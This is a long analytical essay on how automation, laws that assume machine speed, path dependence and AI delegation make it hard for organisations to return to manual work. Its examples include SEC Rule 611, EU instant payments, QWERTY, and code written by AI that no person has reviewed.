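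The harder problem for the sceptic is that an opponent chooses which cases become urgent. If a company reviews every update by hand because 99 in 100 can wait, an attacker will exploit the hundredth. The company therefore has to keep the automatic route working even if it rarely needs it, and the people who decide ordinary cases must be able to recognise the exception in time. Four days before the PHP patches, the only evidence of an urgent case was one attempted attack on a decoy server.

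## Laws that assume automated operation

Even a company with patient customers and no rivals may be unable to return to manual work, because the law can demand speed or precision that people lack. Legislators write rules around the technology of their day and often tighten them as machines improve. A law can give automated work a better legal status than manual work, set a deadline that only a machine can meet, or require the machine itself. How much such a law hinders a return to manual work depends largely on what a firm has to do when the machine fails.

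### Prices that other markets may ignore

In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for shares that trade on several exchanges. Its central provision, Rule 611, requires exchanges and dealers to prevent trades at prices worse than those displayed on another exchange. But the rule protects a displayed price only if it is an "automated quotation", meaning the exchange "immediately and automatically executes" incoming orders against it. Any other price is a "manual quotation", and other markets may execute trades at worse prices.

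Suppose a broker wants to buy 1,000 shares. One exchange's computer offers them at $50.01, and a dealer on another exchange's floor offers them at $50.00 but has to agree to each trade in person. The first exchange can sell at $50.01 straight away, and the buyer pays $10 more than at the dealer's price. If a computer had displayed the $50.00 offer, the first exchange could not have sold at $50.01 until someone had taken the better offer.

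Before 2005, exchanges passed orders to each other over a link that generally gave the receiving market up to 30 seconds to respond, according to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), which proposes to repeal the rule. The SEC treated the two offers differently because a buyer who waited that long for the dealer's $50.00 might find that both offers had gone.

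Protection was valuable to an exchange because it forced the rest of the market to take its prices into account. In letters the SEC cites, the online broker Robinhood and a former exchange executive link the NYSE's switch to electronic quoting to this rule. The SEC accepts that markets might have automated without it, so the rule may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

Under Rule 611, an exchange whose computers fail can keep trading without a fine, but it must immediately label its prices as manual, and it loses the rule's protection as soon as people take over. Other markets may also disregard the prices of any exchange with technical problems, under an exception known as self-help. If the NYSE's floor staff had tried to keep trading by voice when its systems stopped in July 2015, every other market could have ignored their prices.

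### Ten seconds to credit an account

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks that offer ordinary euro transfers to offer instant ones too. The money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour, and the bank cannot charge more than for an ordinary transfer. Banks in the euro area had to be able to receive instant payments from January 2025 and send them from October 2025. The ECB (2025) notes that the banks' shared rules moved the checkpoints for processing a payment from 10, 20 and 25 seconds to 5, 7 and 9.

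Suppose a bank receives one instant payment a second, and a clerk needs a minute to read it, find the account and credit it. If payments arrived evenly, sixty clerks working at once could keep up. But each payment would still take a minute, six times the ten-second limit, and hiring more clerks would not make it faster, because they cannot usefully share the work on one payment. NATS, by contrast, could at least have estimated the cost of hiring enough typists to replace most of its flight plan software.

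The ten-second deadline has also changed when bank staff do sanctions checks. Banks must not pay people under EU sanctions, so software compares names with the sanctions lists and staff investigate the near-matches. Ten seconds leaves no time to screen every payment, so the regulation makes banks check their own customers against the lists at least once a day instead (Payment Expert, 2026). If a bank has five million customers and one in 10,000 resembles somebody on a list, staff have 500 cases to investigate. At ten minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work, and most of the customers they clear will not need another look the next day. Staff can still do this work because the law separated it from the processing of each payment. A bank that went back to investigating individual payments would miss the deadline for each one it stopped to examine.

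If the sending bank has no confirmation within ten seconds, the regulation requires it to restore the payer's account, according to Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024). The European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Payments* describes an older version of the banks' rules, under which the sending bank could ask what had happened but could not reject the payment by itself while it waited for an answer.

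The payer can then use an ordinary transfer, which the bank must complete by the end of the next business day, or a day later if the order is on paper. People can meet that deadline if there are few enough payments. Under the regulation, the ten seconds for an instant payment ordered on paper begin only when the bank has entered the order into its system.

Banks can be forgiven short outages in instant payments. The Euro Banking Association's *Communication on PSP unavailability in the SCT Inst inter-PSP space* (2018) notes that the scheme expects banks to be available around the clock but recognises that they may be temporarily unavailable. But a bank that switched permanently to handling instant payments by hand would break the law with every payment, and national authorities could penalise it.

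### Settlement by the next day

Since 28 May 2024, most American share trades have had to settle by "the first business day after the date of the contract", one day sooner than before. For trades on behalf of institutions such as pension funds, a companion rule requires brokers to have procedures for finishing the paperwork "as soon as technologically practicable" and by the end of the trade day. The standard therefore becomes stricter as software gets faster, even if the rule isn't amended.

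People can settle trades in a day, as they did on the New York Stock Exchange in the 1920s. As trading grew, the exchange allowed more time, and in 1968 the limit reached five business days. Computers made it possible to cut that to three days in 1995, two in 2017 and one in 2024. So the number of trades is the only reason people couldn't meet the one-day limit without computers, but they couldn't meet the ten-second limit for payments even if a bank received only one a week.

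The industry worried most about affirmation, the step in which a fund manager or its bank agrees that the broker has recorded a trade correctly. The cut-off moved from 11:30 a.m. on the day after the trade to 9 p.m. on the day of the trade. The market closes at 4 p.m., so firms now have five hours to affirm trades made at the close, down from nineteen and a half. If a firm has 2,000 of these trades and a clerk needs three minutes for each, the work takes 100 hours, which used to require five or six clerks working through the night and now requires twenty in one evening.

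The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation reported that firms affirmed about 73% of institutional trades by the new cut-off in January 2024 and about 95% soon after the change. New software accounts for some of that rise but not all of it, because some European and Asian fund managers also moved staff to American hours.

A firm that misses the cut-off can still settle the trade on time through a separate instruction, for a higher fee. The buyer and seller can also agree to a later settlement date when they make the trade, although a firm that needed this every time would have to find partners willing to wait.

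The EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to move to next-day settlement on 11 October 2027. The EU already fines late deliveries, at around 0.01% a day for actively traded shares, or €100 on €1 million. A firm that sold €1 billion of shares a year and delivered every one a day late would pay about €100,000, not much more than the cost of a clerk or two. If the fine were the only consequence, a small firm could afford to go back to manual work. The bigger problem would be that every late delivery could make its trading partners late with their own.

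### Automatic altitude-keeping

Aircraft measure their height by air pressure, which changes more slowly with height in thin air, so altimeters used to be less reliable at high altitude. Controllers therefore kept aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet, compared with 1,000 feet lower down. Better equipment allowed Europe in 2002 and the United States in 2005 to reduce the separation to 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, which increased the number of levels in that band from seven to thirteen.

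To fly there, an aircraft needs two independent altimeters, an alarm and, in the words of the American rule, "at least one automatic altitude control system". In smooth air, the system must keep most newer aircraft within 65 feet of the chosen height. A pilot can hold a height by hand, but only with constant attention. If an airliner is flying at 240 metres a second and its path tilts one degree from level, it climbs or descends nearly 14 feet every second, so a pilot who looks away for twenty seconds could be 275 feet off.

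If the automatic system fails in flight, the crew tells the controller, who either keeps other aircraft 2,000 feet away or sends the aircraft down below 29,000 feet. Aircraft without the equipment may always fly below that altitude, where pilots may also fly by hand. Jets burn more fuel in the thicker air, which makes the flight more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Controllers can also admit some unequipped aircraft, such as those on military and humanitarian flights, to the band.

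These allowances work because few aircraft need them at once. An unequipped aircraft at 35,000 feet takes up three levels, since no other aircraft can fly near it at 34,000 or 36,000. If many aircraft needed the same treatment, controllers would have to go back to 2,000-foot spacing for everyone, as they already do temporarily in severe turbulence. They can do that safely at a few minutes' notice, but over busy regions some flights would have to wait on the ground or take a worse route. Controllers know in advance roughly how losing the equipment would reduce service.

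### Oversight without the ability to operate

Some laws require human involvement instead. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many that score loan applicants or help to run water and electricity supplies. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The people overseeing them must be able to understand a system's limits, override it in a particular case and stop it. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts.

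Overseeing a system takes far fewer people than doing its work by hand. Suppose a bank's software decides on 20,000 loan applications a day, and a loan officer needs fifteen minutes for each. Re-examining 1% of them would take 50 hours, or seven people. Deciding all of them by hand would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people. The bank could meet its oversight duty with seven officers, but however skilled they were, they could not keep the loan business open if the software stopped.

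Two parts of the Act come closer to requiring that people be able to do the work themselves. The stop procedure in Article 14 has to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This could reasonably be read to mean that software controlling a city's water cannot reach a safe state unless engineers are ready to run the pumps, but the duty falls on the software's developer, while the pumps and engineers belong to the water company. Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk, but does not specify who should do the work afterwards. A bank can comply by closing its loan desk for a week, but a water company would have to choose between breaking the law and cutting off supply. Other EU laws require such companies to plan for disruption, though a second computer system may be enough to comply.

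So oversight, as the Act defines it, implies little more than an ability to judge individual cases and stop the system. Lawmakers can go further and require people to practise the task itself. American airlines, for example, must train their pilots in simulators to fly by hand, both without reliable airspeed readings and through departures and arrivals. Airlines can comply at low cost because the cockpit still has its controls and a flight needs only two pilots. An equivalent rule for the bank would require it to keep 625 loan officers or prove that it could find them quickly.

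### What repeal would bring back

A government can repeal a rule in months, but how far human operation returns depends on whether people still do the work somewhere. If regulators withdrew the altitude rule, controllers and pilots would already know how to work with the wider spacing. If the EU withdrew the ten-second rule, banks could use clerks again, but customers would be used to paying in seconds and most of the clerks would have other jobs.

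The SEC's proposal is a good test because Rule 611 is the clearest example of a law that put manual work at a disadvantage. On 11 June 2026 the commissioners voted unanimously to propose scrapping the rule, as Gillison (2026) reported in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*. They would also delete the definitions of automated and manual quotations. The proposal leaves in place a similar rule for share options, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Comments closed in August. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that the SEC's trading director, Jamie Selway, expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027, after about 1,200 comments. The decision would come less than ten months after the proposal, though markets have been adapting to the rule for more than twenty years.

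The SEC argues that the trade-through rule makes firms connect to every exchange, however little trading happens there, and has helped drive the races for speed. The number of exchanges has risen from eight in 2005 to seventeen. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) gives the SEC's estimate that a broker connected to all of them spends about $5.7 million a year on data and connections. The SEC also argues that the rule is no longer necessary, because computers now link the markets and brokers have a duty to seek good prices for their customers anyway. Its case for repeal therefore depends on trading staying automated, and none of its reasons involves bringing people back.

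The data support the SEC on this. Rule 611 does not apply outside normal trading hours or to very small trades, and in the second quarter of 2025 no more than 2.4% of these trades went through at a worse price than another exchange was showing. The evidence is weaker for small quotes in high-priced shares, where 1% to 5% of trades on exchanges and 11% to 19% of off-exchange trades above one share went through despite a better price. Trading firms had already built their software to comply with the rule in the rest of the market, so the figures are weak evidence of how a market without the rule would have developed, but they suggest that the software will mostly carry on as before.

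Repeal would remove the floor dealer's legal disadvantage, because no one's price would be protected. It might also allow slower markets. SIFMA (2026) warned the SEC that without the definition of an automated quotation, existing exchanges could add delays and their prices would still count towards the national best price, the benchmark for judging trades. The SEC's staff once set the limit at a millisecond, but an exchange could in theory propose a delay of several seconds, long enough for a dealer to think.

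But nobody would have to trade on the floor. A broker's duty to its customers covers speed and ease of trading as well as price, so it would have good reason to program its computers to send orders elsewhere. The floor would start with the 1% or 2% of trading that involved people there in early 2020, far too small a share to make joining worthwhile for others. The SEC considered alternatives to full repeal, such as protecting only the prices of exchanges with enough volume. Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* describes this as Citadel Securities' preference. It would favour the big electronic exchanges. To bring human trading back, the SEC would have to give slow prices an advantage, which is closer to the reverse of what it did in 2005, and then wait while firms hired and trained people to quote them.

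## Path dependence and lock-in

Repealing Rule 611 would undo only one of the many changes that emptied the trading floor. Few organisations that have lost the ability to work by hand decided to give it up. They made one small change after another, each sensible given the last. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how early choices constrain later ones, mostly where people choose between two technologies. Their models explain part of how organisations become unable to return to manual work.

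### How sensible cuts add up

Suppose a wholesaler keeps a manual fallback with four parts: a telephone order desk, a printed stock list, clerks trained to use both, and enough spare stock to cover the switch. Each part costs £25,000 a year. An outage would cost £1.5 million without the fallback and very little with it, and the firm expects one every ten years. The fallback therefore costs £100,000 and saves an average of £150,000 a year.

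The warehouse manager stops printing the list, which nobody has used for six years. Without it, the clerks can't find anything by hand, so the other three parts of the fallback cost £75,000 a year and protect nothing. The other managers are right to cut them. The firm now saves £100,000 a year but loses an average of £150,000, although only the first cut was a mistake. Bringing back the list before the other cuts would have restored the whole fallback for £25,000 a year. Once all four parts have gone, rebuilding them might cost £400,000, which would take eight years to earn back at £50,000 a year.

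An organisation's routines can be as hard to replace as its buildings. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) likens the information channels and codes an organisation needs to long-lasting equipment. Once the wholesaler's sales office, warehouse and suppliers all identify goods by a product code, a clerk who knows the goods only by name cannot place an order.

### Three definitions

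A process is path-dependent if its eventual outcome depends on what happened along the way, including early accidents. A marble dropped on a ridge may end up in either valley, depending on a breath of wind, whereas one dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it lands. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David defines a random process as path-dependent if the long-run distribution of its outcomes depends on the process's own history.

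A choice has increasing returns if its payoff rises with the number of people who have already made it. This can happen because producers learn from experience or spread fixed costs over more units, or because users need other users to interact with.

Lock-in can occur without path dependence. An earlier choice is locked in when it persists because switching would take too much money or effort, or would require too many others to switch as well.

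### Arthur's table

The economist Brian Arthur published that example in 1989. People choose one at a time between two new technologies, A and B. Each person's payoff depends on how many have already chosen the same technology:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

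The first person gets 10 from A and 4 from B, and rightly chooses A. The eleventh gets 11 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody has tried B. Everyone chooses A, and the gap widens as more people do. But if the first hundred people had all chosen B, the next would get 34 instead of 20. If payoffs rise in steps of ten adopters, the first hundred would also have been better off as a group, with a total of 1,750 instead of 1,450.

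At the start, subsidies totaling about 90 could have led people to choose B, with a little over 6 going to each of the first ten adopters and a little over 3 to each of the next ten. After a hundred people have chosen A, attracting newcomers to B takes about 510 in subsidies. After two hundred, it takes about 1,260 if A keeps improving at the same rate.

This is lock-in without path dependence, since A wins whatever order people arrive in. Arthur also built a version in which the order matters, described in his early paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

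### The random walk

In this version, half of all adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose those who prefer A start with a payoff of 10 from A and 7 from B, while the others get the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff.

At first, everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. But once A's lead exceeds 3/0.1, or 30, even people who prefer B choose A, so the lead can only grow. The same happens if B gets 31 ahead. Mathematicians call these two points absorbing barriers, because a random walk that reaches one never leaves. In general, lock-in occurs once the lead exceeds the strength of the opposing preference divided by the gain from each earlier adopter.

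If A's lead over B follows a fair random walk, one technology reaches the winning lead of 31 after an average of 31², or 961, arrivals. Nobody can tell beforehand which technology will win, even with complete knowledge of everyone's preferences. If A gets ten adopters ahead by chance, its probability of winning rises from 50% to 66%. A subsidy of 1 for each new adopter of B would still attract those who prefer B until A's lead passed 40, but would have no effect after that.

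These results depend on increasing returns. If earlier adopters made no difference, everyone would follow their own preference and the two technologies would tend towards equal shares. If each adopter made a technology less attractive for the next, perhaps by using up the best sites for dams, people would turn to whichever one had fallen behind.

Arthur simplified a good deal by assuming that adopters must choose when their turn comes, never switch later, and consider only the present payoff. He also assumed that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. He acknowledged that none of his models fits the most common real case. In that case, which closely resembles co-adaptation, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and users and surrounding equipment adapt to it. When conditions change, better alternatives cannot get started.

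His model also understates the difficulty of returning to human operation. In the table, a technology that nobody chooses keeps its payoff of 4 indefinitely, but human operation gets worse when nobody uses it, because organisations sell the equipment and close the desks.

### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, offered the typewriter keyboard as a real case of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged his machine's keys from alphabetical order because the typebars, the arms that strike the paper, jammed when a typist hit them in quick succession. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but there were probably not many more than 5,000 in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Later designs avoided the jamming and several makers sold other keyboards, but the industry had largely settled on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

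David attributed QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which people first developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout more useful to everyone else. Retraining a typist was expensive and changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout that typists already knew.

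David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented an alternative in the 1930s, and David cited a wartime US Navy experiment in which typists' extra speed on it repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy study and described serious flaws in it in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996). Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a 75% gain, while 18 typists given more training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later researcher, Earle Strong, the experiment was run by Dvorak himself, who owned the patent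 on the keyboard.

Strong ran his own test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new keyboard as they had on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

QWERTY also suited the early machines well. On an 1896 Remington, two typebars that sat side by side could jam when their letters were typed in a row. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted how often this risk would arise in typing *A Tale of Two Cities*. It arose 158 times with QWERTY, 5,099 times with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 times with an alphabetical one.

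The Dvorak keyboard may still be slightly faster than QWERTY on a machine that cannot jam. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4% faster. Even in a competitive market, that advantage may be too small to make people switch. If retraining takes 100 hours, at a 4% gain someone who types four hours a day would need about 650 working days to recover that time, and someone who types half an hour a day would need more than twenty years. Most people who already know QWERTY are therefore right to keep it. Beginners would not have to retrain, but they would gain little from Dvorak and would have to switch to QWERTY whenever they used someone else's computer.

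### Reactors

Robin Cowan's 1990 history of nuclear power describes how light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, gained an early lead over other designs. The US Navy chose them for its submarines in the early 1950s, partly because they were compact. The first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a design derived from naval work. Government support followed, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water stations at fixed prices, often at a loss. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water had years more operating experience. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in 1969, although Canada kept building heavy-water reactors.

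Light-water reactors are compact, which made them a good choice for their original purpose but matters little in a power station on land. It is hard to say whether they were a bad choice for power stations. Gas-cooled reactors might have become cheaper with the same amount of experience, but nobody can test this because they never got that experience. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, make the same objection to the claim that electric cars would have outcompeted petrol ones if engineers had spent the twentieth century improving batteries.

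### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence that people often confuse. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people knew or could have known of a better option and had a practical way to reach it, but did not take it. Only the third is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because people can profit by correcting such errors.

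In Arthur's table, for example, someone who owned B and expected a hundred adopters could pay the 90 needed to start it and charge later adopters more. B's total payoff is 300 higher, which is more than enough to cover this. (Liebowitz and Margolis give B's total as 2,090, but that counts eleven groups of ten adopters instead of ten.) Liebowitz and Margolis also cite the home video recorder. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975, and the rival VHS reached American shops two years later with a longer recording time. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, despite Sony's head start, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

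David rejected this classification as misleading for policy and of limited use for studying history. He also pointed out that path dependence neither requires nor implies market failure.

The classification is still useful for automation because it separates whether anyone made a mistake from whether people can go back. Based on the evidence of the panel that investigated the 2023 failure, NATS was right not to pay for 200 extra typists, so its dependence on software is first-degree. Toyota's small stock of brake valves was arguably second-degree, since nobody knew which part would fail. Askul's backups look third-degree, since keeping a copy of the stock records in another building is a cheap and familiar precaution.

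A sequence of cuts can be an avoidable error even if each step was efficient. Three of the wholesaler's four cuts were efficient given the cuts already made, but together the four cost £50,000 a year more than they saved. One director who could see all four budgets could have prevented this, which makes it third-degree path dependence. A path that was right when the firm took it can also turn out badly. Suppose outages had become half as common before anyone made a cut, so that the fallback saved only £75,000 a year. Dropping it would then have been correct. If the business later grew until an outage cost £4 million, the average loss would be £200,000 a year. A fallback large enough for the bigger firm might cost £150,000 a year to run and £1 million to rebuild, so it would take twenty years to pay for itself.

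The argument from profit is also weaker for human operation than for video recorders. Sony and its rivals subsidised their formats because they expected to earn the money back, but nobody owns the method of taking orders by telephone, so nobody stands to profit from preserving it across an industry. The losses often fall on others too, as they did on airlines when the NATS software failed. Liebowitz and Margolis define the degrees of path dependence by the total benefit to society, so a step can be efficient for the firm that takes it and still be an avoidable error.

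### From lock-in to breakdown

Lock-in and breakdown are easy to confuse because people keep using the machine in both cases. In lock-in, going back is possible but not worthwhile. In the 1930s, an office could have a typewriter's keys rearranged for $5 and, after some weeks of slow typing, send out its letters as before. In breakdown, people cannot take over the process that day at any price, because human operation needs things that no longer exist and take time to rebuild. For example, a card network could not hire and train 120,000 telephone clerks the same day.

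Before the four cuts, the wholesaler had a fallback and could have worked by hand at any time, with overtime and slower deliveries. It was locked in because the computer was cheaper, but a failure would only have slowed it down. After the cuts, a failure would stop the firm until it had hired clerks, counted the stock and reopened the order desk, which might take three months. The firm did not notice the change because, on any day when the computer worked, the same staff filled the same orders on the same screens as before.

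Lock-in raises the cost of returning to human operation, even for firms that have changed nothing themselves. Firms that never expect to go back have no reason to pay for a fallback, and once they drop it, returning also becomes more expensive for their partners. A firm can discover this increase by rehearsing the return, but only if it still has a fallback.

Liebowitz and Margolis mention that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould and the economic historian Joel Mokyr agreed that societies, unlike species, can return to solutions they once discarded. A return to human operation seems possible, since records, old machines and retired staff often survive somewhere. But people would first have to rebuild the old way of working, and an outage may leave them only hours to do it.

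### The enrichment paradox

A recent model draws the opposite lesson from biology. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, liken people who rely on AI to bacteria that live inside insects and have permanently lost the genes for functions their hosts perform. The model tracks two quantities between 0 and 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

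dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation gives the rate at which capability changes. People learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D, and they learn faster if they already know something. A small constant, ε = 0.01, allows people who know nothing to learn a little. People forget in proportion to how much they delegate, at a rate set by β.

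The second equation gives the rate at which delegation, D, changes. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own. They also delegate more when others do, as measured by D̄, the average delegation across the population. The factor (1 − D)D keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

Under these equations, people tend towards one of two states. If K is below 1, those who start out capable and delegate little end up fully competent, while those who start out weak and delegate a lot end up with no skill. Better AI leads people to delegate more, which erodes their skill and makes delegation even more attractive.

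Park and colleagues ran simulations of 100 people for 200 steps at different values of K. Average capability stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.9. They put the threshold for this drop at about K = 0.85. They estimated K for real systems by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by human scores, which gave 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

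The threshold of 0.85 depends heavily on the simulated people's starting point, a capability of about 0.8 and a delegation rate of about 0.1. The equations' qualitative behaviour changes only at K = 1, where full competence stops being stable. When Park and colleagues started with a capability of 0.95 and almost no delegation, people kept nearly full competence for every K below 1. They attribute the lower threshold to random variation, which can push individuals towards dependence. But with no random variation and the model's baseline rates, the equations started from 0.8 and 0.1 also lead to collapse at K = 0.8, though not at 0.7. So 0.85 is a result for one assumed population and should not serve as a safety limit for AI.

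### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They write in their supplement that, with the AI removed, capability would take about 2,000 steps to climb from zero to a half. Solving their first equation with their values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01, D = 0) gives about 92 steps, and they give 78 elsewhere in the paper. Even if ε were a hundred times smaller, recovery would take only about 184 steps.

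In the model, people regain capability about as fast as they lose it. With everything delegated and β at 0.03, capability takes 77 steps to fall from 1 to 0.1. Without the AI, it takes 85 steps to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. The lock-in comes from preference, since people could go back but keep delegating because the AI is still available and still better than they are.

### Testing the evidence

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate separately in four fields, each from a single observed decline. For endoscopy they used the Polish study, in which detection fell by 21% over about 12 weeks, and obtained a rate (β) of 0.02 a week. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, these fits do not test the model, because one adjustable number can always reproduce one observation. The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss, which suggests that the endoscopy estimate may be too high.

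Some of the model's other inputs are weaker. For navigation, it uses a 30% decline derived from a correlation between satnav use and spatial memory. For aviation, it treats the 38% of pilots who failed a simulator task as a 38% loss of skill in the average pilot, which assumes that those who failed had lost all their skill and those who passed had lost none.

The main test uses the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, from the international PISA tests. The share of people using the internet stands in for D. With three parameters, the model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. Two simpler models explain more, at 96.1% and 98.1%, but have 16 and 30 parameters. Park and colleagues prefer their model on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower is better, and their model scores 521, against 547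 and 541 for the other two.

However, an equation for how scores change also needs a starting score for each country. The three parameters include none, whereas the model with 16 parameters counts one for every country. Adding 15 starting scores would raise the three-parameter model's penalty by 15 × ln(102), or about 69, which would bring its total to 590 and put it last.

Internet use is also a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate, since they may be watching videos. It rose in almost every country, so it would correlate with anything else that changed steadily, such as curricula or class make-up. The average score across richer countries fell by 11 points in the fifteen years to 2018 and by 17 in the next four, which included the pandemic school closures. By then, most pupils in these countries were already online. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot show cause,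 and describe the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

### Skills without surroundings

The model describes skill loss, so its equations have no terms for stock, layouts, staffing, partners or laws. In the model, a supermarket's veteran cashiers would have a capability close to 1 even if the shop no longer had price stickers.

The omission matters most for the advice that Park and colleagues draw from the model. In their simulations at K = 0.9, average capability is 0.13 if the AI never fails and 0.35 if it fails a quarter of the time, because each failure forces people to practise. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises capability by 92%, from 0.16 to 0.31, but this is still well below 0.5, the model's threshold for resilience. To pass that threshold, people have to work without AI two days in five.

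These results assume that people do the work whenever the AI stops, but they mostly cannot once a process has adapted to the machine. Askul's staff, for example, could not practise finding small items by hand without the stock records. Practice days would work in such a process only if the organisation first rebuilt what manual work needs. That takes money and cooperation from partners, which practice does not increase.

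## Work now being rebuilt around AI

Most offices that use AI could still hold practice days without it, because they have so far changed little about how they work. AI models have been able to finish tasks of several hours on their own only since about 2025. Software companies and customer service departments have adapted to them the most.

An organisation might lose AI for an hour, for a month or for good. How much that matters depends largely on whether the AI makes a product or runs a process. A program that an AI wrote last year still runs without the AI, but a chatbot that answers customers stops at once, while customers keep sending questions.

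### Writing code and reading it

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In April 2026 he put the figure at 75%, with engineers approving all of it. The share alone doesn't show how dependent a company is on AI. If Google's total output had quadrupled while AI's share rose from nothing to 75%, its people would be writing as much code as before, and the company could return to its old output immediately. If total output had stayed the same, people would be writing a quarter of what they used to, and the company might no longer employ the people who wrote the rest.

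Output has risen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its staff merged (added to the main program) eight times as many lines of code with the help of its Mythos model. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) saw a similar rise per contributor in the charts of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Before an engineer merges new code, a colleague normally reads it. According to a well-known study of code review at Cisco, reviewers should read no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, because faster readers miss more faults. Suppose a team of ten engineers used to write 100 lines each a day. At 400 lines an hour, reading all of it took two and a half hours a day, or fifteen minutes per engineer. If the team now produces eight times as much code, reading it takes twenty hours a day, or two hours per engineer.

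If the ten engineers can spare only one hour each a day, they read 4,000 of the day's 8,000 lines. After a year of 230 working days, 920,000 lines are unread, and clearing them at the same pace would take another year in which nobody wrote anything new. The team could keep up if everyone read for two hours a day, but if output rose to 32 times the original level, reading would fill the whole working day. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) describes review as the next bottleneck.

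Companies can shorten the review queue by having people read only the code that could do the most damage, such as code that handles payments or passwords. They can also have a second AI review the code, which helps day to day. But a company that loses its AI then loses both the system that writes its code and the one that reviews it.

### Code that nobody has read

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in a 1985 essay, *Programming as Theory Building*, that the most important part of a program is its programmers' understanding of why each part is the way it is and how to change it without harming the rest. Naur thought that nobody could recover this understanding from documents alone, and that a team inheriting a program without its original programmers would often do better to start again.

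Programs have survived the loss of their authors better than Naur expected. Many banks and governments run programs whose programmers retired long ago. But they change these programs slowly, and some have struggled when they needed changes quickly. In April 2020, when the pandemic sent unemployment claims soaring, the governor of New Jersey publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, the decades-old language of the state's claims system.

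When an AI writes a program and no person reads it, nobody ever had the understanding Naur described. Unlike with a shuffled warehouse, engineers can still work out what the code does by reading it, but that takes time. If somebody reports a security flaw in a component of 50,000 lines that nobody has read, reading it at 400 lines an hour takes 125 hours, or about two working days for eight engineers. Each engineer would probably have to read more than an eighth of the code, because a flaw often comes from the way two parts interact. Attackers may exploit the flaw before then, as the PHP emergency showed.

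With the AI available, the same repair might take an hour. Losing AI for an afternoon would do such a company little harm, because its program would keep running. After a month without AI, the company would have a backlog of faults, perhaps including one or two dangerous ones. If the AI never came back, engineers would have to read the whole program or replace it piece by piece, and the amount of work would depend on how much code had built up that no one had read.

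### Bans, outages and a government order

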